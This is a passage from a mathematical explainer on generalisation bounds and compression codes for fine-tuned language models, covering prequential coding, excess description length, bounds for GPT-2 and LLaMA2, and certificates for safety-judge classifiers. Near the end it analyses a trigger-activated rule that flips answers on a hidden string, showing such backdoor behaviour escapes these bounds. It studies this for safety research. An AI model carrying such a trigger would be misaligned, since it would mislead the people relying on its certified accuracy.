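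These experiments also show why a parameter count is not a description length. At the same total size in bytes, 32-bit numbers worked better than twice as many 16-bit ones. The 91% came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, while supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training uses up capacity on irrelevant details of the solutions. In their reinforcement learning runs, the model attempted each problem four times, so the right-or-wrong rewards provided at most four bits per problem in each pass.

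The number of trained values needed also depends on the base model. Llama needed about 500 to reach 85%, and Qwen may have needed fewer because it had seen similar problems in pre-training. With a 14-bit length prefix, the 208-bit adaptor has an Occam gap of about 10 percentage points on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. The theorem behind this guarantee doesn't apply if those problems were in the pre-training data, because the base model then depends on the sample.

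### Sending the labels instead of the weights

Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", describes a trained model without sending any weights. The sender has the training inputs and their labels. The receiver has only the inputs, but both have the same base model and the same training program, including its random seed. They work through the data in batches:

1. Both run the current model on the next batch of inputs and get a probability for every possible label.
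2. The sender encodes the true labels using these probabilities, so that a label with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
3. The receiver, who has the same probabilities, decodes the labels.
4. Both train their models on the batch. They perform the same computation, so the two models remain identical.

After the last batch the receiver has all the labels, and can make any further passes over the data without receiving another message. Both parties end up with the same final model. The total cost is

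$$L_{\text{preq}}=\sum_{i=1}^n-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights just before training on the batch that contains example $i$. This is the model's total loss over its first pass through the data, which training programs usually record anyway.

We can't use this length directly in the Occam bound because the code depends on the sample. The receiver needs the training inputs to decode the message. Published guarantees for language models instead use codes for small adaptors or a related method, requential coding. The next section covers both.

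### Excess description length

The prequential length includes bits that teach the model nothing. If some labels are random errors, for instance, they cost bits however well the model has learned the task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the cost that would remain with the final model. Their excess description length (EDL) is

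$$\mathrm{EDL}=L_{\text{preq}}-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

where $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss, in bits per label, on fresh examples from the training distribution.

Suppose there are 400 examples with four possible labels each. The model starts by guessing at random, so its initial loss is two bits per label, and its final test loss is 0.5 bits.

| Batch of 100 | Bits per label | Cost of the batch | Excess over the final loss |
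|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 200 | 150 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 120 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 80 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 60 | 10 |
| Total | | 460 | 260 |

The final model would need about 200 bits for 400 new labels, so the excess is 260 bits. On a graph of training loss, the excess is the area between the first-pass curve and the final test loss. Donoway and colleagues interpret it as the generalisable information that the model absorbed from the labels. They prove that the expected excess is not negative if no training step is expected to make the model worse on the training distribution. Training for too long can violate this condition and make the excess negative.

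Their paper also contains a theorem called a generalisation bound. Unlike the bounds in the previous section, it expresses the final test loss as the average loss during the first pass minus the excess per example. In the example above, this gives $1.15-0.65=0.5$. The equation is correct, but it cannot predict the test loss, because computing the excess requires measuring that loss first.

### Random labels, decisive examples and rare inputs

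Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models of learning to clarify what the excess measures. If the labels are random, nothing in the training data helps to predict new ones. With four equally likely labels, encoding each one takes two bits both during and after training, so the excess is zero. A clearly positive excess is therefore evidence that the model found a real pattern.

A single example can be enough to identify the right rule. A language model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may show which kind of answer the user wants. The extra bits needed to learn this are counted only once, but the improvement applies to every later question, so a few extra bits can accompany a large gain.

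According to Donoway and colleagues, such an example contributes $\log_2 k$ bits, where $k$ is the number of possible labels. They assume that only one candidate rule fits the example and that the same number of rules predict each label. Both can hold only if there are as many labels as rules. If the rules are divided unevenly among the labels, the contribution can be larger. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes" for some input. If the answer is "yes", the label takes ten bits to encode and identifies the rule, so the excess is also ten bits. But such surprises are rare, and averaged over the rules that might be true, a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit.

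Rare inputs have little effect on the excess. A rule that saves $\Delta$ bits per label on a share $\pi$ of the inputs lowers the average loss by only $\pi\Delta$. If the correct rule saved one bit on each of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, the average loss would fall by less than a thousandth of a bit per label. Two BERT copies could therefore have almost the same excess even if only one had learned the rule that HANS tests.

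### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that the base model already has, or it may teach a new one. Donoway and colleagues expect to be able to distinguish these cases by how the excess grows with the amount of data. When fine-tuning brings out an existing ability, the first examples have most of the effect, and the excess per example falls from then on. When it teaches a new one, the excess per example should rise before it falls.

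Their model of teaching has $K$ separate concepts. Each example belongs to one of them at random, and seeing a concept once reduces the loss on it by $\Delta$ bits. After $n$ examples the expected excess is approximately

$$K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

With 100 concepts and $\Delta=1$, the excess per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. It is low at first because the model has seen few of the concepts and still does badly on new inputs. It falls later because further examples mostly repeat concepts the model has already seen.

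In experiments on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning, *Bits That Count* (2026) found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues preview experiments in which LoRA began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trainable parameter for elicited abilities, but at one bit or more for taught ones. Teaching the model a skill beforehand reduced the information it later needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

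Still, the shape of the curve isn't conclusive. In the concept model, a new skill that consists of a single concept also gives a falling curve, because one example teaches the whole skill. Learning the answer format can also distort the early part of the curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A model's loss can also fall without its abilities improving. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The version with 32 billion weights recovered substantial reasoning performance, but those with 1.5 and 7 billion improved little or got worse, even though their validation loss fell. A measure based on loss could count that fall as useful information.

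### Counting the directions that matter

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings produce the same predictions. It measures how many directions in weight space affect the loss near the trained weights $w^*$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. For small $\epsilon$,

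$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and the multiplicity $m$ makes only a minor correction. If a model has two weights and the loss rises quadratically in both, the region is an ellipse with an area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss does not depend on the second weight, the region is a strip with a width proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically therefore adds $1/2$ to the LLC, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds $1/4$, and one that does not affect the loss adds nothing.

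Urdshals and colleagues connected this quantity to minimum description length. They constructed a code that gives shorter codewords to models that occupy more volume in weight space, since fewer digits are enough to specify them. With $n$ training samples, a precision of about $1/n$ in the loss is sufficient, and the description then takes about

$$\lambda\log_2 n$$

bits, apart from smaller terms. With a million samples, an LLC of 100 gives about 2,000 bits. If a model had a million weights and all of them mattered, $\lambda$ would be 500,000 and the length about ten million bits. The proof assumes i.i.d. data and a model family that can represent the true distribution exactly.

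A less formal argument links the LLC to quantisation. Rounding $d$ weights to a grid with spacing $h$ divides weight space into cells with a volume of $h^d$. If a cell must be no larger than the region of acceptable loss, then $h^d\le\epsilon^\lambda$, ignoring the minor correction. The number of bits needed per weight is then about

$$b^*(\epsilon)\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

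Equal volumes don't guarantee that the cell fits inside the region, so this is a rough estimate.

To estimate the LLC, the researchers take noisy training steps around $w^*$, with a penalty for moving too far away, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_w[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here $L_n$ is the training loss and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low-loss weights. Urdshals and colleagues applied this to many pre-training checkpoints of the Pythia language models (14 million to 6.9 billion weights). For each checkpoint, they also found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with a higher LLC needed finer rounding. Straight-line fits to this relationship had an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, although the researchers excluded some checkpoints from the fits.

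This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the LLC and the required precision rose during training, and almost any quantity that grows steadily during training would correlate with the required precision. The LLC estimates are also implausibly low. They are in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights, which would imply that these models need only a tiny fraction of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic and warn that the estimates depend on the sampling settings.

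The experiments also cover only pre-training. The proposed code assumes that sender and receiver share an architecture, not a base model, so $\lambda\log_2 n$ describes the whole model. Nobody has yet shown that the change in the LLC during fine-tuning gives the number of bits fine-tuning added.

### Where the measures disagree

Two training runs can reach the same weights but have prequential codes of different lengths. Donoway and colleagues give the example of linear regression with two learning rates, one ten times the other. Both runs can reach the same optimum, but the slower one predicts worse during training, so its prequential code is longer. Its excess is also larger, because the final test loss is the same for both. A code for the weights would be the same length for both models, and their LLC would also be equal.

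Data order has a similar effect. Reordering i.i.d. examples doesn't change the expected prequential length, but it changes the length in a particular run. The 100 BERT copies saw the MNLI examples in different orders, so their prequential lengths would differ even if some copies had ended with identical weights. Comparisons between models therefore need the same training program and either the same order or an average over several orders.

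Memorisation makes the two measures disagree in the opposite direction. A model that has memorised 1,000 random labels with four options needs a weight description of about 2,000 bits, because the description must be enough to rebuild the model, and anyone with the model and the inputs could recover the labels. Its excess is still zero, or negative if memorising has made it overconfident on new inputs, because the excess measures only how much fine-tuning improves predictions on new data from the training distribution.

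That restriction is part of the definition of EDL. The proof that the expected excess is not negative requires training and test examples to come from the same distribution. If the model in the worked example had a loss of 1.5 bits per label on another distribution, using that figure would give $460-600=-140$ bits. This would reflect the model's poor performance on the new data, but would no longer measure how much it had learned from the training labels.

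## How tight are the bounds for language models today?

For some fine-tuned language models, the best bounds are now close to the measured error. Lamb and colleagues trained a safety judge on 300,567 examples and bounded its error at 16.9% with 95% confidence. Its error on a separate test set was 16.2%. On another dataset, with only 792 examples, a model fine-tuned from the same eight-billion-weight base has a bound of 36.0% and a test error of 15.8%. Both results use adaptors of roughly a hundred bits. Ordinary LoRA adaptors have vacuous bounds on both datasets.

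### The first bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in nine billion tokens of web text.

The usual loss for this task is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It has no upper limit, because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the Occam bound needs a loss with a limited range. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mixed the model's predictions $p_\theta$ with uniform guessing, a step they call prediction smoothing:

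$$p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i})=(1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$, $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\alpha$ is the share of guessing. Every token now has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss lies in an interval of width

$$\Delta=\log_2\left(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right),$$

and the Occam gap grows by this factor. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. With $\alpha=0.1$, the interval is 18.8 bits wide and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. With $\alpha=0.01$, smoothing adds almost nothing, but the interval widens to 22.2 bits. The researchers may choose $\alpha$ after training if they add the bits that record it to the description.

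Tokens in the same document depend on one another, which violates the independence assumption. Lotfi and colleagues avoided this by treating each document as a single example, with the average loss per token as its loss. This is valid, but it leaves far fewer examples than tokens, so the model's description has to be very short. They shortened it with a method called SubLoRA, which writes the weights as

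$$\theta=\theta_0+\mathrm{LoRA}(Pw).$$

The starting weights $\theta_0$ are random, and $P$ is a fixed random matrix that expands a short vector $w$ into the entries of LoRA's thin matrices. Training changes only $w$. A receiver can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a seed, so the description needs only the rounded entries of $w$ and a few settings.

For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, the results in bits per token were:

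| Training method | Bound | Loss on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The SubLoRA model's bound is only 1.6 bits above its validation loss, but that loss is more than twice the ordinary model's. The SubLoRA model also often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary model writes reasonable sentences but has a vacuous bound, so the only meaningful guarantee is for a model that writes too poorly to be useful.

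### Tokens as data

In a follow-up paper, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as data without assuming independence. Fix a model $h$ and go through the training text one token at a time. Let $Z_i$ be the model's expected loss on the next token, given the text so far, minus its actual loss:

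$$Z_i=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\middle|\,x_{<i}\right]+\log_2 p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

The average of $Z_i$ over possible next tokens is zero whatever the earlier text was, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. A gambler's winnings in a series of fair games are also a martingale, because each game has zero expected profit even if the stakes depend on earlier results.

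Hoeffding's inequality needs independence only to split the mean of a product into a product of means. For a martingale, we can instead remove one factor at a time, starting with the last token. Given any earlier text, the mean of the last factor is below a fixed limit, so we can replace the factor with that limit and move on to the token before it. The result is Azuma's inequality, which has the same form as Hoeffding's. The union bound over codewords works as before, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the code satisfies

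$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\middle|\,x_{<i}\right]\le-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log_2 p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i})+\hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\hat\Delta$ is the root-mean-square width of the loss interval.

The left-hand side of the bound is the model's average loss when every context in the training text is kept fixed and only the next token is redrawn. If the text contains "The judge was paid by the", the bound covers the average loss over all the words that could have come next. It does not cover the model's risk on new documents, even ones from the same source, because they can contain contexts that never occur in the training text.

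Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative because many contexts have several plausible continuations, so a model can't do well just by memorising the ones it saw in training. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2, using Meta's LLaMA2-7B to redraw the tokens, and found that it had a 98% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. But larger models do better on both measures, and four models are too few to show that the quantity predicts anything beyond what size does.

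Treating individual tokens as data points made the bounds much tighter. An ordinary small GPT-2, with its weights rounded after training, had a bound of 7.6 bits per token. Lotfi and colleagues also trained versions that were given only the last few tokens. With four tokens of context, the bound was 7.9 bits. A table of how often one token follows another had a bound of 10.5 bits. A bound of 7.6 bits therefore requires more than statistics about pairs of tokens, but a model that uses only the last four tokens can achieve almost the same bound.

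The method also works for much larger models. With 1.2 trillion tokens of data and weights rounded to two bits, LLaMA2-7B had a bound of 4.28 bits per token and an error bound of 47.5% on its top predictions. LLaMA2-70B fits the text better, but its bounds were looser, at 6.39 bits and 58.3%, because its description takes about 0.12 bits per token of data, compared with 0.012 for the smaller model. By the formula, the description length adds about 20 percentage points to the larger model's error bound and about 6 to the smaller model's.

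The versions of LLaMA2 fine-tuned for chat had looser bounds than the originals. The bounds concern how well a model predicts general text, and chat training had made the models worse at this. The bounds don't guarantee anything about how well the models answer users.

### Coding a model through text it generates

Rounding always charges for every weight, even if training barely used it. A prequential code avoids this, but for a language model it must encode the whole training text, including everything unpredictable in it. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found that such a code could be longer than the weights themselves at 32 bits each. In their alternative, the model being coded, called the student, trains on text that it generates itself. A second model, the teacher, trains on real data and guides the selection of that text. Each training step works as follows:

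1. The student generates a series of candidate batches from a random seed that sender and receiver share.
2. The sender uses the teacher's probabilities to select one candidate. The selection rule ensures that the selected batch has the same distribution as text generated by the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the number of the selected candidate.
4. Sender and receiver train their copies of the student on that batch.

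The number takes few bits if the student already writes much like the teacher. Suppose the student writes "yes" one time in eight and the teacher always writes it. The first "yes" is then the eighth candidate on average, and giving its position takes about three bits. In general, a step takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)$ bits plus a small overhead, where $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution over batches and $P_t$ is the student's. If the two distributions are identical, only the overhead remains, however unpredictable the text is.

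The receiver needs only the messages, the student's starting weights and the training program. Only the messages depend on the training data, so the code is valid for a generalisation bound. Sending a model this way would be impractical because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence, but the bound requires only the message length. Researchers can calculate that length by sampling text directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

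Qiu and colleagues used this length in a refined version of the token-level bound:

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C.$$

Here $C$ is roughly the description length per training token, in natural-logarithm units, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies. They trained models of different sizes on the same two billion tokens and found that both the bound and the test loss improved with size. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach a given loss because they learned more from each example. With four-bit rounding, by contrast, the bounds were competitive only for small models trained on a lot of data for their size.

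They also increased the data along with the model, at 20 tokens per weight, which is about the most efficient use of computing power. The requential code then took around one bit per weight, and fewer for larger models. It gave tighter bounds than four-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding did not harm the model at all. For a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, the term $C\ln V$ is about 0.4 at one bit per weight and about 1.5 at four bits. If the number of bits per weight continues to fall as models grow, the guaranteed gap will approach zero.

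The guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher that trained on the real data. The code also includes information that the student learned early and later forgot, so it may still be much longer than necessary. The method could code fine-tuning if the student started from a base model, but Qiu and colleagues tested only models trained from scratch.

### Certificates for fine-tuned safety judges

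Lamb and colleagues report the most complete results for fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned five existing safety classifiers from the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on four datasets. The resulting judges read a user's prompt, an AI model's response, or both, and label the text safe or unsafe. The researchers computed bounds for two losses, the error rate and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label), giving 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss.

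Lamb and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with several smaller adaptors. LoRA-XS trains only 4 or 16 numbers per weight matrix. The smallest adaptors are versions of TinyLoRA, the method used in the 13-parameter maths experiments. In these versions, all the matrices in a layer share one to four trained numbers. Their own variant, LoRA-GT, shortens the description of the trained numbers further.

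LoRA-GT saves bits by storing one scale for the whole model instead of one per layer. At two bits, each trained number is rounded to −1, 0 or 1, and the receiver multiplies it by the scale to recover its approximate size. The larger Llama Guard has 32 layers, so one trained number per layer takes 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, for a total of 576. With one shared scale, the total is $64+16=80$ bits. The published bounds also count a few more bits for the random seed and the choice of settings.

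A shared scale is less precise because numbers much smaller than the scale are rounded to zero. At two bits, choosing a scale large enough for the biggest number raised the loss on the training sample by 0.125 on average. Searching for the scale with the smallest total rounding error reduced this increase to 0.065.

The table shows the range of error rates and bounds across the five base models, after rounding:

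| Dataset | Training examples | LoRA test error | LoRA-XS test error | LoRA-XS bound | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9–11% | 14–16% | 96–100% | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8–12% | 10–25% | 89–97% | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 11–12% | 14–19% | 32–40% | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14–15% | 16–18% | 21–24% | 16–21% | 17–23% |

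LoRA's bound is 100% in every row. On BeaverTails, its adaptors take between 800,000 and 28 million bits, or about 3 to 93 bits per training example. The effect of dataset size is clearest for LoRA-XS. One of its adaptors for the smaller Llama Guard takes 2,588 bits. That is more than three bits per example on a dataset the size of Egida, but less than a hundredth of a bit per example on BeaverTails.

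The best degree of rounding also depends on the amount of data. For LoRA-GT, two bits per number gave the best average bounds on the two small datasets and four bits on the two large ones. With hundreds of thousands of examples, a few dozen extra bits barely affect the bound, but errors from coarse rounding affect it as much as they do with less data.

### The best bound and the lowest error

In all 40 cases, LoRA-GT had the tightest bound but a higher test loss than ordinary LoRA. On BeaverTails, its bounds were 16.9% to 22.6%, and its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. Most of this increase was already present before rounding, so it comes mainly from training so few numbers. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, because Lamb and colleagues had no useful bound for selecting its settings and reported those with the lowest test error. All the adaptors used the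 same random seed, so we cannot tell how much the results would vary between runs.

Anyone who chose between these two adaptors by their bounds would therefore have picked the less accurate judge every time. This is consistent with the theorem, because a small guaranteed gap means that the training error is a reliable estimate of the risk, but that error may still be higher than a larger adaptor's.

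Lamb and colleagues also report that ranking adaptor types by description length gives the same order as ranking them by bound in 39 of the 40 cases. They conclude that the adaptor's complexity matters more for tightness than the base model's size. This is true of the bounds largely because the formula includes the adaptor's description length and omits the base model's. The ranking does not show that shorter adaptors make fewer mistakes on new data.

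The selection method matters less when the adaptors are of the same type. For the smaller Llama Guard, Lamb and colleagues compared nine settings of LoRA-GT and selected one either by its bound or by its error on held-out data. Across the four datasets, the average test error was 21.7% when they used the bound and 20.9% when they used held-out data. The largest difference was on Egida, where they selected one trained number per layer at two bits using the bound, and four numbers at four bits using held-out data. The shorter adaptor had a bound of 39% and a test error of 20.4%, compared with 57% and 16.8% for the longer one. But Egida's test set has only 196 examples, so the difference in test error is seven examples.

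### What held-out data can guarantee

A bound computed from held-out data doesn't depend on the model's description length, because the model is fixed before that data is used. Two adaptors with the same held-out error have the same bound, even if one takes a thousand bits to describe and the other a million. Ordinary LoRA adaptors can therefore have a useful guarantee too.

The drawback of held-out bounds is that the held-out examples can't be used for training. Lamb and colleagues varied the share of examples held out from 0.1% to 50%. When this share was very small, the compression bound was tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. Held-out bounds became tighter than compression bounds once the share reached about 10% on the two small datasets and 1% on Aegis. On Egida, 10% is only about 80 examples. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other.

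A held-out bound based on the 196 examples in Egida's own test set would be roughly 16% to 20% for the LoRA judges, even after allowing for the choice between several settings. The compression bounds for LoRA-GT on the same dataset are 36% to 40%. So if the aim is only to guarantee a low error rate, and a few hundred extra labels are available, it is better to test a larger adaptor on held-out data. Compression bounds are most useful when labels are so scarce that training needs all of them. They also connect the guarantee to a property of the model, which a held-out test cannot do.

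The original safety classifier, with no adaptor, is another useful comparison. It takes no bits to describe, so all 792 Egida training examples can serve as held-out data for it. If it misclassified fewer than about 32% of them, its bound would be lower than the best LoRA-GT bound of 36%. Lamb and colleagues' tables list only fine-tuned judges, so it is unclear how much of the guarantee is due to fine-tuning.

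### Other routes to a certificate

Several other methods avoid compressing the model itself. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, train a simpler surrogate model that has a good bound of its own, and measure how often it disagrees with the model of interest. Whenever the original model $f$ is wrong, either the surrogate $h$ is wrong as well or the two disagree, so

$$R_D(f)\le R_D(h)+\Pr[f(x)\ne h(x)].$$

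Estimating the disagreement requires additional examples from the same distribution. Neither model can have trained on these examples, but they need no labels. The original model can have any architecture and any number of weights. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and a compressed version of BERT, both of which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. In principle, the method could also bound a LoRA judge's error by using a LoRA-GT judge as the surrogate. If the LoRA-GT judge had a bound of 17% and the two disagreed on at most 8% of inputs, the LoRA judge's bound would be 25%. Because the disagreement can only add to the surrogate's bound, the original model gets a worse bound even when it is more accurate than the surrogate.

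Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, count features instead of weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If the data activate only $P$ of the $m$ features in the dictionary, the complexity is at most

$$P\ln\frac{em}{P},$$

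which limits the number of ways to choose those $P$ features. The method assumes that the language model and the autoencoder were both fixed before anyone drew the certification data, and that one set of $P$ features is sufficient for nearly all inputs. The bound must also include the loss caused by replacing the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

With about 50,000 samples, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's method gave non-vacuous bounds for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2B. However, a bound for a model fixed in advance needs no complexity term, and they acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly would give a tighter one. They defend their method as a way to relate generalisation to the model's internal features, but it gives a worse performance guarantee than an ordinary held-out test.

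Black-box tuning caps the length of the model's description before training begins. In each round, a program generates several candidate adaptors, receives only the index of the one that scored best on the training sample, and uses it to generate the next set. With eight candidates per round, each index takes three bits, so 100 rounds take 300 bits. Anyone with the base model, the program and its seed can rebuild the final model from these indices, no matter how many weights have changed. With 7,500 training examples, the Occam gap would be about 12 percentage points. This holds only if the program receives no other information about the sample. Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition, because each gradient can carry far more than three bits about the examples used to compute it.

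All these methods assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the data used to compute the bound. Lamb and colleagues explicitly exclude distribution shift. Each of their certificates covers one source of prompts and, where the judge reads responses, one way of generating them, including the model, system prompt and sampling settings. The distribution can include attacks, as in Egida, which consists of attempts to make models produce harmful responses. But any change to the source of prompts or the way responses are generated requires a new labelled sample and a new bound. The responses in Egida come from a mixture of ten models, so a certificate for the mixture doesn't apply to any one of them alone.

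## What fails when the test data differ from the training data, and can the bounds be repaired?

The bounds assume that the training examples are independent, that the test data come from the same distribution, and that neither the code nor the base model depends on the sample. All three assumptions can fail for language models. If the examples are dependent or the base model has already seen them, there is usually a practical remedy, such as recounting the examples or collecting new ones. A change of distribution is harder to fix. Some bounds allow for one, but they need information about the new distribution and are vacuous for kinds of input that the training distribution never produces.

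### Dependent examples

Examples can repeat and still be independent. If many users ask the same question, a set of independently drawn questions will contain it many times. Independence fails when one example determines another, for instance when several websites copy the same page or when a dataset's makers write ten paraphrases of each prompt. The sample size used in the bound is then too large. Suppose a dataset of 792 examples contains four copies each of 198 independent ones. For the 80-bit adaptor from the earlier example, the gap appears to be 0.20 with $n=792$, but it is 0.41 with the correct $n=198$.

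Deleting exact copies corrects the count of examples. Near copies can be grouped, with each group's average loss counted as one example, just as the first language-model bounds treated a whole document as one example. Near copies also affect held-out tests, because the test error will probably be too low if paraphrases of one prompt end up in both the training and test sets. The martingale bound for tokens does not require independence, but it covers only the contexts that occur in the training text.

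In reinforcement learning, the model generates part of its own training data. Each answer depends on the current weights, which depend on earlier answers and their rewards, so the answers are neither independent nor from one fixed distribution. A bound can still use the problems as its examples if they were drawn independently. The final model must then attempt every problem again, and its error on these attempts serves as the training error. The rewards recorded during training can't be used for this because they come from earlier versions of the model. For the 13-number adaptor trained on GSM8K, this gives 7,500 examples, even with four attempts per problem.

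An agent that browses the web or edits files also changes what it will see next. A whole episode can then count as one example if the starting situations are independent, but this leaves far fewer examples than actions.

### A base model that has seen the sample

Suppose a base model memorised the labels of 792 examples during pre-training. A 20-bit adaptor that makes the model output those labels has no training errors on these examples, so the zero-error bound limits its risk to about 2%. On new examples, the model might do no better than a coin toss. The bound's proof fails because those examples helped determine which model each codeword stands for.

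The certificates for safety judges rely on this assumption too. Lamb and colleagues used four standard evaluation sets for safety models. They write that they are not aware of these sets being in the base models' training data, which does not rule out the possibility.

A prior may depend on data as long as the bound is computed on other data. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) use an existing method based on this in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. They train a network for one pass on a random part of the training set and centre the prior on the resulting weights. They then continue training on the whole set, centre the posterior on the final weights, and compute the bound only on the part that the prior did not use. Similarly, if a base model's pre-training data include some of the labelled examples, the bound can be computed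 on any that are newer than all of the pre-training data.

### Why a shorter code cannot fix a change of distribution

Let $h$ be a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and let the trigger be a five-character string that never occurs in inputs from the training distribution $D$. A second rule, $h'$, gives the same answer as $h$ when the trigger is absent and the opposite answer when it is present. If the decoder has a built-in instruction to reverse the answer whenever a given string occurs, $h'$ can be described by the description of $h$ plus the string. At eight bits per character, the string adds 40 bits, for a total of 1,040.

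With 10,000 training examples and $\delta=0.05$, the Occam gaps are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1000\ln 2+\ln 20}{20000}}\approx 0.187 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1040\ln 2+\ln 20}{20000}}\approx 0.190.$$

The two rules agree on every training example, so they have the same training error. They also have the same risk on $D$, and both bounds hold. But if $h$ is right on every triggered input, $h'$ is wrong on all of them.

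The extra 40 bits depend on the choice of code, so they don't indicate that $h'$ will fail. Another code, also fixed in advance, could give the 1,000-bit codeword to $h'$ and the 1,040-bit one to $h$. Swapping the codewords doesn't change the sum in Kraft's inequality, so the theorem holds for both codes. Shortening the descriptions to 10 and 50 bits would reduce the gaps to 0.022 and 0.043, but $h'$ would still fail on every triggered input. More data from $D$ would also shrink the gaps without affecting the failure, and a held-out test on data from $D$ would not detect it.

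A bound that depends only on training error and code length therefore cannot be useful on triggered inputs. To hold for $h'$, it would have to be 100% at that training error and 1,040 bits, so it would also be 100% for every harmless rule with the same training error and code length. No code length is short enough to avoid this, because a suitable code can give $h'$ a codeword of any length.

The theorem assumes nothing about how training works, so it does not rule out $h'$, though ordinary training may never produce it because nothing in the data rewards the exception. A model can also fail under shift without an added exception. The word-overlap shortcut, which fails on HANS, is arguably simpler than the correct rule for entailment.

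If the trigger does occur in $D$, with probability $\pi$, a bound on the risk under $D$ also limits the error rate on triggered inputs. Mistakes on those inputs count towards the overall risk, so their error rate is at most $R_D(h)/\pi$. If the risk is 5% and the trigger occurs in 10% of inputs, the limit is 50%. At the same risk, if the trigger occurs in 5% of inputs or fewer, the limit is 100% or more and therefore uninformative.

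### When the inputs overlap

The same idea works for any new distribution $D'$ that favours some inputs over others. Let

$$w(x)=\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}$$

be the density ratio, which measures how much more common an input is in the new distribution, and let $W$ be its largest value. The bound assumes covariate shift, so that only the inputs change, and overlap, which means that every input that can occur under $D'$ can also occur under $D$. Then

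$$R_{D'}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\right]\le W\,R_D(h).$$

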